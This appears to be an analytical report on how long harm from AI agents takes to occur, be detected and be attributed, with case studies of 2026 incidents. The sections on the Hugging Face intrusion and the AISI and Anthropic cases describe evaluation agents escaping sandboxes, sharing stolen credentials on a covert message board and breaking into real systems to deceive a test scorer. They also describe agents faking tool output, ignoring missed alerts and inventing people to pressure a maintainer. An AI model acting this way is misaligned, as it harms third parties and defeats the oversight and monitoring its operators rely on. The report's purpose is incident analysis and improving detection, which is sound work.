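# How long harm from AI agents takes to occur, to be noticed and to be traced to the agent

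## Four moments in an incident and the three delays between them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as running code or using websites. Agents edit databases, send messages, install software and spend money, often with nobody watching each step. When an agent causes harm, the harm may begin later than the action that caused it. People may notice the harm only some time after it begins, and they may need longer still to work out that an agent caused it. The length of each delay affects whether anyone can stop the harm while it is small, and whether the people harmed can hold someone responsible. In this report, the developer is whoever built the model, the operator is whoever runs the agent, and the affected party is whoever bears the harm. The developer and operator are sometimes the same organization.

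In an invented example, a company uses an agent to maintain its billing system. On 2 March the agent changes a pricing rule. The new rule takes effect with the next round of bills, on 5 March, and from then on the company overcharges some of its customers. On 19 March a customer notices the error and complains. On 23 March an engineer searches the company's logs and finds that the agent made the change. The delays are three days between the action and the harm, fourteen between the harm and its discovery, and four between the discovery and the tracing, for a total of twenty-one days.

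### The moments and the sum

Four moments fix these delays. The *action time* is when the agent took the action that counts, by a stated rule, as the start of the incident. *Harm onset* is when the first loss, exposure or disruption covered by the stated definition of harm occurred. *Detection* is when a named party first recognised that something harmful or unauthorised had happened. *Attribution* is when somebody tied the event to an agent, at a stated level of detail. Subtracting each moment from the next gives the action-to-harm delay, the detection delay and the attribution delay, and the three add up to the whole:

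attribution − action = (harm − action) + (detection − harm) + (attribution − detection)

The arithmetic is trivial, since the middle terms cancel, but the total doesn't show how long each delay lasted. The billing incident took 21 days from the first moment to the last. The same total could describe a harm that began at once, was noticed the next morning and then took nearly three weeks to trace to the agent, which would be a quite different problem for the company from the one in the example.

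The word "stated" matters in these definitions because the length of a delay depends on which cause it is measured from. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have long had this problem. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a person whose head injury permanently disturbs their balance and who, many years later, falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The head injury, the ice, the shoes and the missing handrail are all part of one causal mechanism. The delay before the fracture is many years if measured from the head injury, but only a moment if measured from stepping on the ice.

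Agent incidents have the same structure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces them back from the agent's errors in handling the task, to the conditions of the particular deployment (the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered), to choices in training and design. In the billing case, an investigator could start from the developer's training decisions the year before, the day in February when a manager gave the agent write access, or the edit on 2 March. Starting in February instead of on 2 March would add weeks to the action-to-harm delay. We start the clock at an action of the agent because the delays here are about what agents do. A long run may still contain several actions that could count as the start.

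Rothman and Greenland date the onset of a disease from its earliest stage, not its first symptoms. By the same convention, the billing harm starts with the first wrong charge, whether or not anybody felt it. The date of onset also depends on what counts as harm. If an agent copies private records to a public folder, the harm starts at the moment of copying if exposure counts, but if only financial loss counts, it starts when somebody uses the records to steal, which may be months later or never.

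Any of the three delays can be zero. The action-to-harm delay is zero when the action is itself the harm, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file. The attribution delay is zero when the person who notices the harm already knows whose agent caused it, for example because they watched their own agent empty a folder.

The detection delay can also be negative. Suppose a colleague reads the new billing rule on Tuesday 3 March and sees that it is wrong, but cannot get it reversed before Thursday. Detection then comes two days before harm, and the delay is −2 days. If the colleague does reverse it on the Tuesday, no harm ever begins. The action-to-harm delay and the detection delay are then both undefined, and all that remains is the single day from action to detection. Ezell and colleagues quote a term from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, that fits such cases: an AI "hazard"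 is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. It would be a mistake to enter these cases as zeros, which would invent a harm. Dropping them has a cost too, because they include the quickest catches. (A negative action-to-harm delay, on the other hand, only means that the investigator picked the wrong action.)

Some delays have not ended yet. If nobody has traced an event to an agent, we know only that the attribution delay is longer than the time elapsed so far, which statisticians call censoring. Incidents that nobody has found are missing from the data altogether, which they call truncation.

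### Whose detection?

The definition of detection requires a named party because different people find out at different times. In the billing case, for example, an analyst at a bank might notice on 12 March that the company's charges have jumped and conclude that they are wrong, but tell nobody at the company. The company's staff, who receive the customer's complaint on 19 March, might not accept that the customer is right until 20 March.

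| Observer | Detection | Detection delay | Attribution delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank analyst (outsider) | 12 March | 7 days | 11 days |
| Customer (affected party) | 19 March | 14 days | 4 days |
| Company (operator) | 20 March | 15 days | 3 days |

All three rows describe the same incident, and each totals 21 days when the three days from action to harm are included. Choosing a different observer for detection moves days between the detection and attribution delays but doesn't change the total, provided that attribution means the engineer's discovery on 23 March. The date of attribution also depends on the observer. A customer who never reads bills and learns the whole story from a refund letter on 30 March has a detection delay of 25 days and an attribution delay of zero.

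A company that reports "we found the problem within a day" may honestly be counting from the complaint. Mandiant, a security firm that investigates computer intrusions, already separates its cases by who noticed. According to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), victims first found evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of its 2025 investigations, an outside party told them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in 14%. In ransomware cases, where attackers want payment, they announced themselves 44% of the time. How people discover harm depends on the kind of harm, and there is no reason to expect agent incidents to be more uniform.

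An alert (an automatic signal that something is unusual) does not count as detection until a person, or the system in charge of responding, recognises what it means. If the company's billing software flagged an odd total on 6 March but nobody read the message, the company still detected the problem on 20 March. The same applies to an admission of error in the agent's transcript, the stored record of its reasoning, actions and tool results in one run.

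Many agent errors will not trigger an alert. Herbert Lin points out in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that an investigation has to begin by establishing that something went wrong, which is harder when a computer produces an undesirable result that follows correctly from its inputs. The overcharging is an example, because the billing software correctly applied a bad rule.

### Traced to what?

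"Traced to the agent" can mean several things, and security researchers faced the same ambiguity before agents existed. Lin imagines an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas, which is controlled by an intruder in Greece. The intruder belongs to a Russian crime group whose leader has a close friend in Russian intelligence. Investigators can attribute the attack to a machine, to the person who pressed the keys, or to the party they hold ultimately responsible. Lin argues that the right kind of answer depends on what the decision-maker wants to do with it, since a machine's address may be enough to block the traffic but is no use to a prosecutor.

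It is useful to distinguish four levels of attribution: to some AI agent, to a particular operator's agent, to a particular run, and to a step within that run. Each level can be reached on a different date. In the billing case, the engineer reaches the first three together on 23 March, because the company runs the agent and the log entry identifies the run. If the engineer then reads the transcript and finds on 26 March where the agent misread an instruction, the attribution delay is four days to the run and seven days to the step. Both figures are correct, but delays from different companies are comparable only if they are measured to the same level.

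The lowest level is easy to overlook, and in some cases it is the hardest. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on spotting loss of control over AI from publicly available information, distinguishes ordinary security attribution, where the question is who caused the activity, from suspected loss of control, where the question is what caused it. An odd pattern of activity might come from a misaligned system, a human who has taken over a system, normal operation in unusual conditions, or somebody staging autonomous behaviour for commercial reasons. Analysts need to rule out some of these explanations before they try to identify the operator.

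*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve the problem of identifying an agent's operator. It defines agent attribution as determining, from an observed interaction that an AI agent produced, the operator responsible for deploying it. The paper describes this as difficult because the evidence is split between two parties. The affected party sees the messages or the network traffic but not the account behind them. The company that hosts the model has logs tied to accounts, but cannot tell which of its many sessions an outside complaint concerns. Harm can therefore be detected, and even stopped, well before it is attributed. The paper's example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack before anyone had connected it with OpenAI.

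These levels are not always reached in order. The overcharged customer knows from the start which company sent the bill, and so in a sense knows the operator, without suspecting that an agent was involved. The customer has not yet traced the overcharge to an agent, but may already know enough to get a refund.

Lin notes that attribution usually becomes a concern once investigators have decided that an incident was foul play. With agents, that filter would exclude many important incidents, because a well-meaning operator's agent can do harm that nobody intended, as Chocron and colleagues stress.

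Attributing an incident to the responsible step requires the most evidence, which outsiders seldom have. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have exposed confidential data. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. Public notices describe what happened but omit the logs and reasoning records that would show why the agent complied with a malicious instruction, so outsiders have been able to trace the problem to the product but not to the responsible step.

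A long detection delay can also leave the attribution delay with no end, at least at the finer levels, because records may be deleted before anyone looks for them. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or longer if it detected a policy violation, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to keep nothing. Under a 30-day limit, the transcript of 2 March would be gone by early April. If the customer had complained on 10 April, the engineer might still have found the agent's edit in the billing system's own history, but the reasoning behind it would probably be lost. Mandiant reports the same effect in ordinary intrusions, where 90 days of logs are too few to show how an intruder who has been in the system for a long time first got in.

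### Where the idea comes from

Computer security has a similar standard measure called dwell time. Mandiant (2024) defines it as the period an attacker is on a system "from compromise to detection". If we treat the compromise as the action, dwell time is the sum of the action-to-harm delay and the detection delay. That makes sense for defenders, who want the intruder out whether or not anything has been stolen yet. It is less suitable for agents, which often have permission to be on the system. The billing agent had been working there for weeks without its presence being a problem.

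The STIX Project, which maintains a common format for sharing information about cyber threats, breaks security incidents down more finely. It provides separate time fields for the first malicious action, the initial compromise, the first theft of data and the discovery of the incident. Five more fields cover opening, containment, restoration, reporting and closure. For a theft of data, these fields are enough to compute the first two delays, but none of the nine records the time of attribution. The format defines discovery as the time when the organisation, rather than any other observer, learned of the incident.

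Epidemiology makes a closely similar distinction between when harm starts and when it is found. A textbook chapter from San José State University, drawing on Kenneth Rothman's work from 1981, defines the induction period as the time from the causal action until disease becomes inevitable, and the latent period as the time from then until clinical signs appear. Together they make up the "empirical induction period". Induction corresponds to the action-to-harm delay and latency to the detection delay. As in the broken hip example, an induction period is long or short only in relation to a particular cause.

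Epidemiologists can rarely observe the two parts separately. *In search of induction and latency periods*, a study of how to look for clusters of disease among people who move house, treats both periods as unobservable in practice, so it tries a range of plausible values and checks whether the result changes. The National Academies' *Veterans and Agent Orange*, on the health effects of herbicides, adds that a disease may be neither apparent nor detectable when it begins, and that prolonged exposure makes the true latent period hard to establish. The same difficulty arises when an agent makes a slightly bad decision every day for a year. Many other agent incidents are easier to date than diseases, because billing systems and databases record the time of each change. As long as those records last, an investigator can often use them to date the onset of harm directly.

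### What "delayed harm" leaves open

The three delays help to test a prediction about agents. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) names four characteristics that make a system more agentic: it can reach a goal without being told how, it affects the world without a human in between, it acts as if designed to achieve a measurable objective, and it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. The paper warns that such systems could cause systemic and delayed harms, and defines a delayed harm as one "whose cause has a non-immediate impact". It describes these harms as harder to analyse than immediate ones. It does not go as far as claiming that more agentic systems cause harm that is both delayed and hard to trace, but this stronger claim is worth testing because it covers all three delays.

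Read strictly, their definition covers only the action-to-harm delay, but not all of their examples fit it. One is a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed to higher rents across the United States. If it did, the first tenant to overpay presumably did so on one of the first leases the algorithm priced, but it took time for anyone to see the pattern.

The same ambiguity appears in *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same lead author. It describes "delayed and diffuse" impacts that may take sustained attention even to notice, and gives the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff for a company over a long period. If that agent is biased, the harm begins with the first candidate it wrongly rejects, but detection may take years because the bias might show only across many decisions or many companies. The paper also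 describes agents that may take several consequential actions in quick succession and do significant damage before a human notices. Separating the delays explains why harm from agents appears both slow and very fast, because the harm can start almost immediately in both cases but people take different lengths of time to notice it.

The right response depends on which delay is long. A long action-to-harm delay is helpful in itself, because it leaves time to catch the mistake, as the colleague did on the Tuesday. A long detection delay calls for better monitoring. A long attribution delay calls for better records and a way to tell whose agent is whose. Of the measures that Chan, Ezell and colleagues assessed in 2024, real-time monitoring mainly helps with detection, while agent identifiers and activity logs mainly help with attribution.

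Greater agency also may not lengthen every delay. When an agent acts without a human in between, harm should occur sooner but take longer to detect, because nobody has to approve the change first. Planning over long periods could delay harm. Leaving the method to the agent probably makes the responsible step harder to find, because no person chose it. Unlike most employees, however, an agent may leave a transcript of its work.

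A fair test of the claim must therefore compare agents with people or simpler programs. Chocron and colleagues observe that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, and that human attackers create the same gap between victim and culprit. They think existing investigative methods are enough for individual incidents, and doubt only that investigators can keep up as the number of incidents grows. Taking four days to trace the billing error would support the claim only if the company would have traced the same edit faster had an employee or a simpler program made it.

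## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, timed from both sides

The billing example was easy to date because one company held all the records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and each company held part of the evidence. Hugging Face posted a short disclosure on 16 July and a long reconstruction on 27 July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that ends with a table of events timed to the minute. The two companies' accounts together are enough to date all four moments, although the moment when Hugging Face noticed is uncertain by about two days. All times here are in UTC.

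### From the sandbox to the public announcement

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct connection to the internet. The agents could still fetch software packages through an internal server. They exploited flaws in that server to get out of the sandboxes, and also used it as an improvised message board, where agents in separate runs exchanged notes. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

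At 00:06 on Wednesday 8 July, agents loaded a page from a public bug tracker, their first contact with the internet in this episode. Later that day, agents began trying to fetch material for their tasks from Hugging Face. On 9 July they took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing platform, and made it their base outside OpenAI. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board.

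The intrusion proper began on Saturday 11 July. At 04:35 an agent uploaded a crafted data file to Hugging Face, and at 04:38 one of Hugging Face's production machines returned internal configuration data. An agent ran its first command on a production machine at 16:07. Within 13 hours the agents had gone from controlling one machine's workload to having administrator-level access in several clusters. They copied private source code shortly before 01:00 on Monday 13 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the 27 July reconstruction, the last recorded action came at 14:14 that Monday, after the security team had cut off network access.

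Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

### Three minutes, three days or six weeks

If the harm is the loss of data from Hugging Face's production systems, it began at 04:38 on 11 July. The delay from action to harm then depends on which earlier action it is measured from.

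| Action chosen as the start | Time (UTC) | Delay to the first production data |
|---|---|---|
| Upload of the crafted file | 11 July, 04:35 | 3 minutes |
| Discovery of the 14 user credentials | 10 July, 09:41 | 19 hours |
| First action that Hugging Face recovered | 9 July, 02:28 | 2 days 2 hours |
| First internet access in July | 8 July, 00:06 | 3 days 4.5 hours |
| Administrator access to OpenAI's package server | 26 June, 20:15 | 14 days 8 hours |
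| First unauthorised relay through that server | 26 May, 18:24 | 45 days 10 hours |

Every row starts from something an agent did, so the rule of counting only agents' actions leaves all six candidates standing.

The three-minute figure is the right one for deciding how to guard an upload system. A scanner that needed ten minutes to examine each file would have finished seven minutes too late. But the figure is misleading as a description of the whole incident, because the agents had been reaching the internet for three days by the time of the upload, and OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation on any of those days.

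Two facts support starting on 26 May. That evening agents used the package server to reach outside addresses for the first time, and they did roughly the same in July. OpenAI also trained the research model while the message board and an unintended route to the internet were both available, and it later found that some of this training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. What agents did in May might therefore have helped shape the model that attacked Hugging Face.

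But such an influence is a distant cause, like the training choices at the far end of Ezell and colleagues' causal chain, and does little to establish when this incident began. Agents had opened a route in May and gained control in June, but they lost both on 5 July, when OpenAI took the compromised server offline and revoked their credentials. On 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. The agents that got out on 8 July used a separate, previously unknown flaw.

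Other activity on 26 May looks even more like the start of the intrusion. Agents in a different workload found six exposed Hugging Face user tokens, used them to create a repository on the site, and set up a relay there. If the intrusion is dated from the agents' first unauthorised use of a Hugging Face account, it began no later than that day. OpenAI says that it has no evidence connecting this activity with the July intrusion, and that the workload was unrelated. Having no evidence of a connection is weaker than finding that there was none, and the statement comes from the company whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's reconstruction can't be used to check for a connection, because the actions it recovered start on 9 July.

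The evidence best supports 8 July as the starting point. From then on, the published events run without a break from internet access to the search for material on Hugging Face, the outside base, the credentials and the upload. OpenAI also dates the "relevant events" of the intrusion from that day. The bug-tracker page had nothing to do with Hugging Face, so a stricter analyst might prefer to start a few hours later, when agents first tried to fetch files from the site, which would shorten the delay by less than a day. Three days and four and a half hours is a reasonable headline figure for the delay, provided that it is reported alongside the three minutes from upload to loss.

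The delay also depends on which harm marks its end. The agents were running commands inside the Modal customer's program on 9 July, before they entered Hugging Face's systems. If harm to any third party counts, the delay from internet access falls from 76 hours to about 28 or 32.

The two figures differ because the companies' records disagree. Hugging Face's reconstruction, as noze reports it, puts the start of the agents' commands there with full administrative rights at 04:01. OpenAI's table lists the first execution of any code there at 08:30 and the first confirmed administrative rights at 11:34. Hugging Face probably has the better evidence. Its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine while fighting the intrusion, according to the passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). A disagreement of several hours makes little difference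 to a delay of three days. It would make a delay of three minutes unreliable if the two times came from different companies, but the times of the upload and the first data both come from OpenAI.

### When Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the statement of Thursday 16 July, says that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and that the attacker had moved through its clusters "over a weekend". The company therefore probably noticed the intrusion on Monday 13 July. It must have noticed before 14:14, because it had cut the agents off by then. If it was Monday, the detection delay was between 1 day 19 hours and 2 days 10 hours.

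Press reports suggest an earlier detection date. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Counting back from Monday puts detection on Saturday 11 July, the day the first data leaked, which would make the detection delay less than a day.

Both accounts could be true if the Journal's sources were counting from Saturday's first signals and the company from Monday, when it recognised the compromise. Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, noze reports, but nobody raised their priority or pieced them together. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, makes a similar point in a post for SANS, a security training organisation. He says the agents' early probing appeared as low-confidence events, each too minor to escalate.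 Hugging Face says it eventually discovered the compromise by correlating signals. It also says it has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this did not happen over the weekend of 11 July.

That is a guess. The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and somebody may simply have confused the length of the intrusion with the length of the response. Detection came between a few hours and 2 days 10 hours after the first loss. Monday is the more likely day, partly because it fits the company's own words and partly because a signal on Saturday that nobody understood would count as an alert rather than as detection.

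Responding on Saturday could have prevented a good deal more harm than responding on Monday. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, including those at their outside base. According to noze's daily counts, the agents had taken 71% of these actions by the end of Saturday and 94% by the end of Sunday. They had finished escalating to administrator-level access by early Sunday morning. A team that understood the signals on Saturday afternoon would have had a chance to stop that escalation. By Monday, the agents had already reached nearly everything they were going to reach, and a team could only have evicted them.

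### How the two investigations met

By 16 July, three days after the likely date of detection, Hugging Face had reached the lowest level of attribution. It could say that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from end to end. Its analysts first tried to study the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The analysts then ran an open-weight model on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that they say would usually take days. They still didn't know which model had powered the agents or who was running them.

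After reading the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI already had records of the agents that carried out the attack, but nobody there had connected them to it.

OpenAI began investigating because of a different attack. At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in accounts linked to the package server. Agents in the evaluation environment were now breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity was not part of the chain of actions that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, and its responders saw no connection at the time. While investigating, they found that agents had been storing stolen material in an account at an outside storage service. They preserved the account's files, which included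 Hugging Face credentials.

On 20 July OpenAI told Hugging Face about those credentials so that Hugging Face could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and that its investigation had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology drawn from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, identifies this exchange as the point when OpenAI realised there had been only one incident.

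Matching the intrusion to the agents required evidence from both companies. Hugging Face had a hostname that belonged to OpenAI, but an outsider might not recognize the name of an internal server. OpenAI had transcripts in which the agents discussed the attack at length, but it was running tens of thousands of agents and had no reason to look for this attack among them. Chocron and colleagues were referring to this division of evidence when they described agent attribution as difficult. The companies' accounts still differed on the day of the announcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI described a break-in through stolen credentials and an unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later report combines the two accounts, saying that agents found exposed user credentials and got in by publishing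 a malicious dataset on the site.

It was also partly luck. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would have had no alert on 19 July, and nothing in its report suggests that another search was under way. Hugging Face had called in forensic specialists and gone to the police, and they might eventually have identified the hostname, but how long that would have taken is unknown.

The delays look different for the two companies, although both timelines start at the first loss of data and end at the match on 20 July.

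| Observer | Learned of the harm | Detection delay | Attribution delay (to the operator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 13 July, possibly 11 July | about 2 days, possibly under 1 | about 7 days, possibly 9 |
| OpenAI | 16 or 17 July, from Hugging Face's disclosure | 5 to 6 days | 3 to 4 days |

The total is about nine days in both rows. Counting from 8 July, the whole incident took between twelve and thirteen days from action to attribution. Most of that time passed after Hugging Face had detected the attack, and much of it after Hugging Face had stopped the attack.

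Tracing the intrusion to an individual agent took longer. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an outside review published on 26 August, reports that agent 38148c found Hugging Face credentials and later designed the malicious upload. Investigators therefore traced the decisive step to one agent at some time between 20 July and 26 August, 7 to 44 days after the likely date of detection.

By OpenAI's account, it told Hugging Face on the day it discovered its connection to the attack and told the public a day later, so the reporting delay (the time from attribution to notice) was a day at most. Tom's Hardware's headline, that OpenAI "took ten days to tell" Hugging Face, counts the whole time from the attack to the public announcement. For the rest of that time OpenAI did not know it was connected to the attack, which is arguably worse than reporting late. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms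 publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, more usefully concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, because the company was unaware of the breach for a week.

### An alert in June that changed nothing

OpenAI had one earlier chance to learn what its agents were doing. At 20:15 on Friday 26 June, two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator access to the package server. This was a separate incident in which OpenAI was both the operator and the affected party, and its delays need to be timed separately.

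If unauthorised control of a server counts as harm, the harm began at 20:15 and the delay from action to harm is zero. If only disruption counts, the delay is eight days, because heavy agent activity first made the server unavailable late on 4 July.

On 27 June, at most 28 hours after the agents gained control, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic check of which services on a network will respond. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

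So the run continued, and on 29 June agents executed their own code on the server for the first time. The server went down on 4 July. During the recovery, at 19:50 on 5 July, responders opened a security incident, just under nine days after the agents gained control and about eight days after the alert. This time they found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and other signs of an administrator-level compromise.

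The detection is hard to date, but 5 July seems a better choice than 27 June. OpenAI doesn't say in its account that the responders knew about the administrator access, and the decision to continue suggests that they took the activity for odd but tolerable test behaviour. A port sweep may not look alarming in a test where agents are supposed to hack something. If the compromise was detected on 5 July, the attribution delay is about minus eight days, because the responders knew which evaluation was responsible for the activity before anybody understood how serious it was. The case for 27 June is that a person who finds agents using a server as a stepping stone has arguably recognised something unauthorised. On that reading, the next eight days were a failure to respond.

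"OpenAI" is also too broad a category to use when timing detection. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. The responders of 27 June saw the board too. Yet according to the company's own report, the board's existence was still not apparent on 5 and 6 July to the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents. By then, part of the company had known for about 40 days something that these leaders needed to know. A record that lists only OpenAI as the detecting party would include just one of these dates, which would hide the delay within the company.

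On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI fixed the compromised server and the flaws it had found there. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. Sixteen hours later they had a new message board. A fuller understanding in June might have protected Hugging Face if it had led OpenAI to pause the evaluations or watch for another message board. Patching alone would not have been enough, since the agents found new flaws.

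OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

Responders acted much sooner on the alert of 19 July and began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours after it. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

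OpenAI's most severe alerts now page responders at any hour. If the teams they reach cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity, whereas on 27 June the default was to let it continue. The new default seems to be the more important reform, because in June people had already read the alert but had not reached a judgement about it.

OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach, which would have made the detection delay negative. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI is judging the monitor against an incident it has since studied in detail. The page would also have helped only if the person who received it had reacted differently from the staff on call in June.

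### The outside review and later corrections

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August, and took no payment but accepted free use of its models. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

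The review does not cover missed signals. Greenblatt notes that its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, and almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the account of the 27 June alert. The account is more credible because it embarrasses the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed what the responders knew or why they let the run continue.

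According to the review, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board. The messages began on the evening of 8 July, more than two days before Hugging Face lost any data, and within a few hours over 50 agents had sent more than a thousand. Around 700 agents eventually took part in the attack. They wrote about it openly in their reasoning, where one reacted to discovering the board with "OH MY GOD!" Nobody was reading the transcripts on 9 July, though anyone who had would easily have seen that something was wrong.

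The reviewers also found a reason to be cautious about dating events from transcripts. In about 7% of those they examined, agents had made a tool's recorded output misleading, for instance by appearing to run one command while running another. All the cases they saw were small tests, and they found no sign that agents had altered the underlying source of the transcripts. The reviewers had to reconstruct some timestamps, lacked a small part of the agents' communications, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material because there was too much for three people. These problems are unlikely to change an estimated delay of days, but they might matter for one of minutes.

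Both companies revised their accounts as they learned more. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists the changes up to mid-August. In the most important change for this timeline, Hugging Face corrected its wording to separate the whole recovered campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the activity inside its own systems, which lasted about two and a half. Treating the longer figure as the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face would put the onset of harm on 9 July and add two days to the detection delay. On 30 July Hugging Face also clarified that the makers of ExploitGym had no part in the incident, and that an unknown third party had set up the program on Modal that the agents used as their base.

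The explanation for the attack also changed. In July Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. The agents wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's report, published on the same day as the review, still describes them as looking for solutions. Six weeks after the attack ended, investigators agreed on whose agents had carried it out and on most of the steps, but not on the reason.

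## What developers and testers found in their own alerts and logs

After OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, other developers reviewed stored transcripts of their own tests. Several found intrusions that were weeks or months old. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for dangerous abilities, learned of its incident from an alert during the evaluation. In each case, agents given a hacking exercise had targeted real organisations or people. The delays before discovery ranged from about three days to at least six months.

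### The alert at AISI

In late July AISI was comparing two simulated networks it uses as hacking exercises, and ran seven models through them 122 times in total. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. On the morning of 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

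Over the following hours and days, staff searched the transcripts of all 122 runs by hand and with automated scans. They counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. The alert had led AISI to one of these runs, and the search found the others. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. In the worst episode, an agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve its code, but the maintainer refused.

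AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, most of them from one sustained effort by a single agent. Recording them as 19 separate incidents with the same detection date would make one successful alert look like many.

The hour measures containment, not detection. The agents' activity began on 25 July, between two and a quarter and three and a half days before AISI noticed it, depending on when that day it started. AISI acknowledges that the alert came from general security monitoring, not from anything built to watch the evaluation. A side effect of the agent's work triggered the alert, while the malicious code and fake identities had triggered none.

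AISI's investigation has not identified any resulting harm, so the only delay to record is the time from the action to its detection. The entry should read "no harm known" and include a date, because AISI published its report only a week after the alert.

It also depends on what counts as harm. A member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's code ran it in an isolated environment. According to a diagram from AISI's technical paper, reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent briefly had access to that environment. If any unauthorised access counts, harm did occur and the detection delay is probably positive. Counting this access as harm seems a stretch, though, because the person had set up the environment to contain such code.

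AISI may not have been the first to notice. The same diagram shows someone warning publicly that the proposed change contained malware, and the agent replying that it did not. The agent must still have been running when it replied, so the warning came at most an hour after AISI's alert and quite possibly before it. Whoever posted the warning recognised the attack but had no sign of whose agent was behind it. AISI told GitHub before publishing on 4 August, and they worked together to notify the users the agent had dealt with. Those users probably learned whose agent it was several days after AISI did.

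### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

Anthropic had no alert and found its incidents by reviewing its cyber evaluations. It began the review on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all such evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that all three happened in tests run with Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open.

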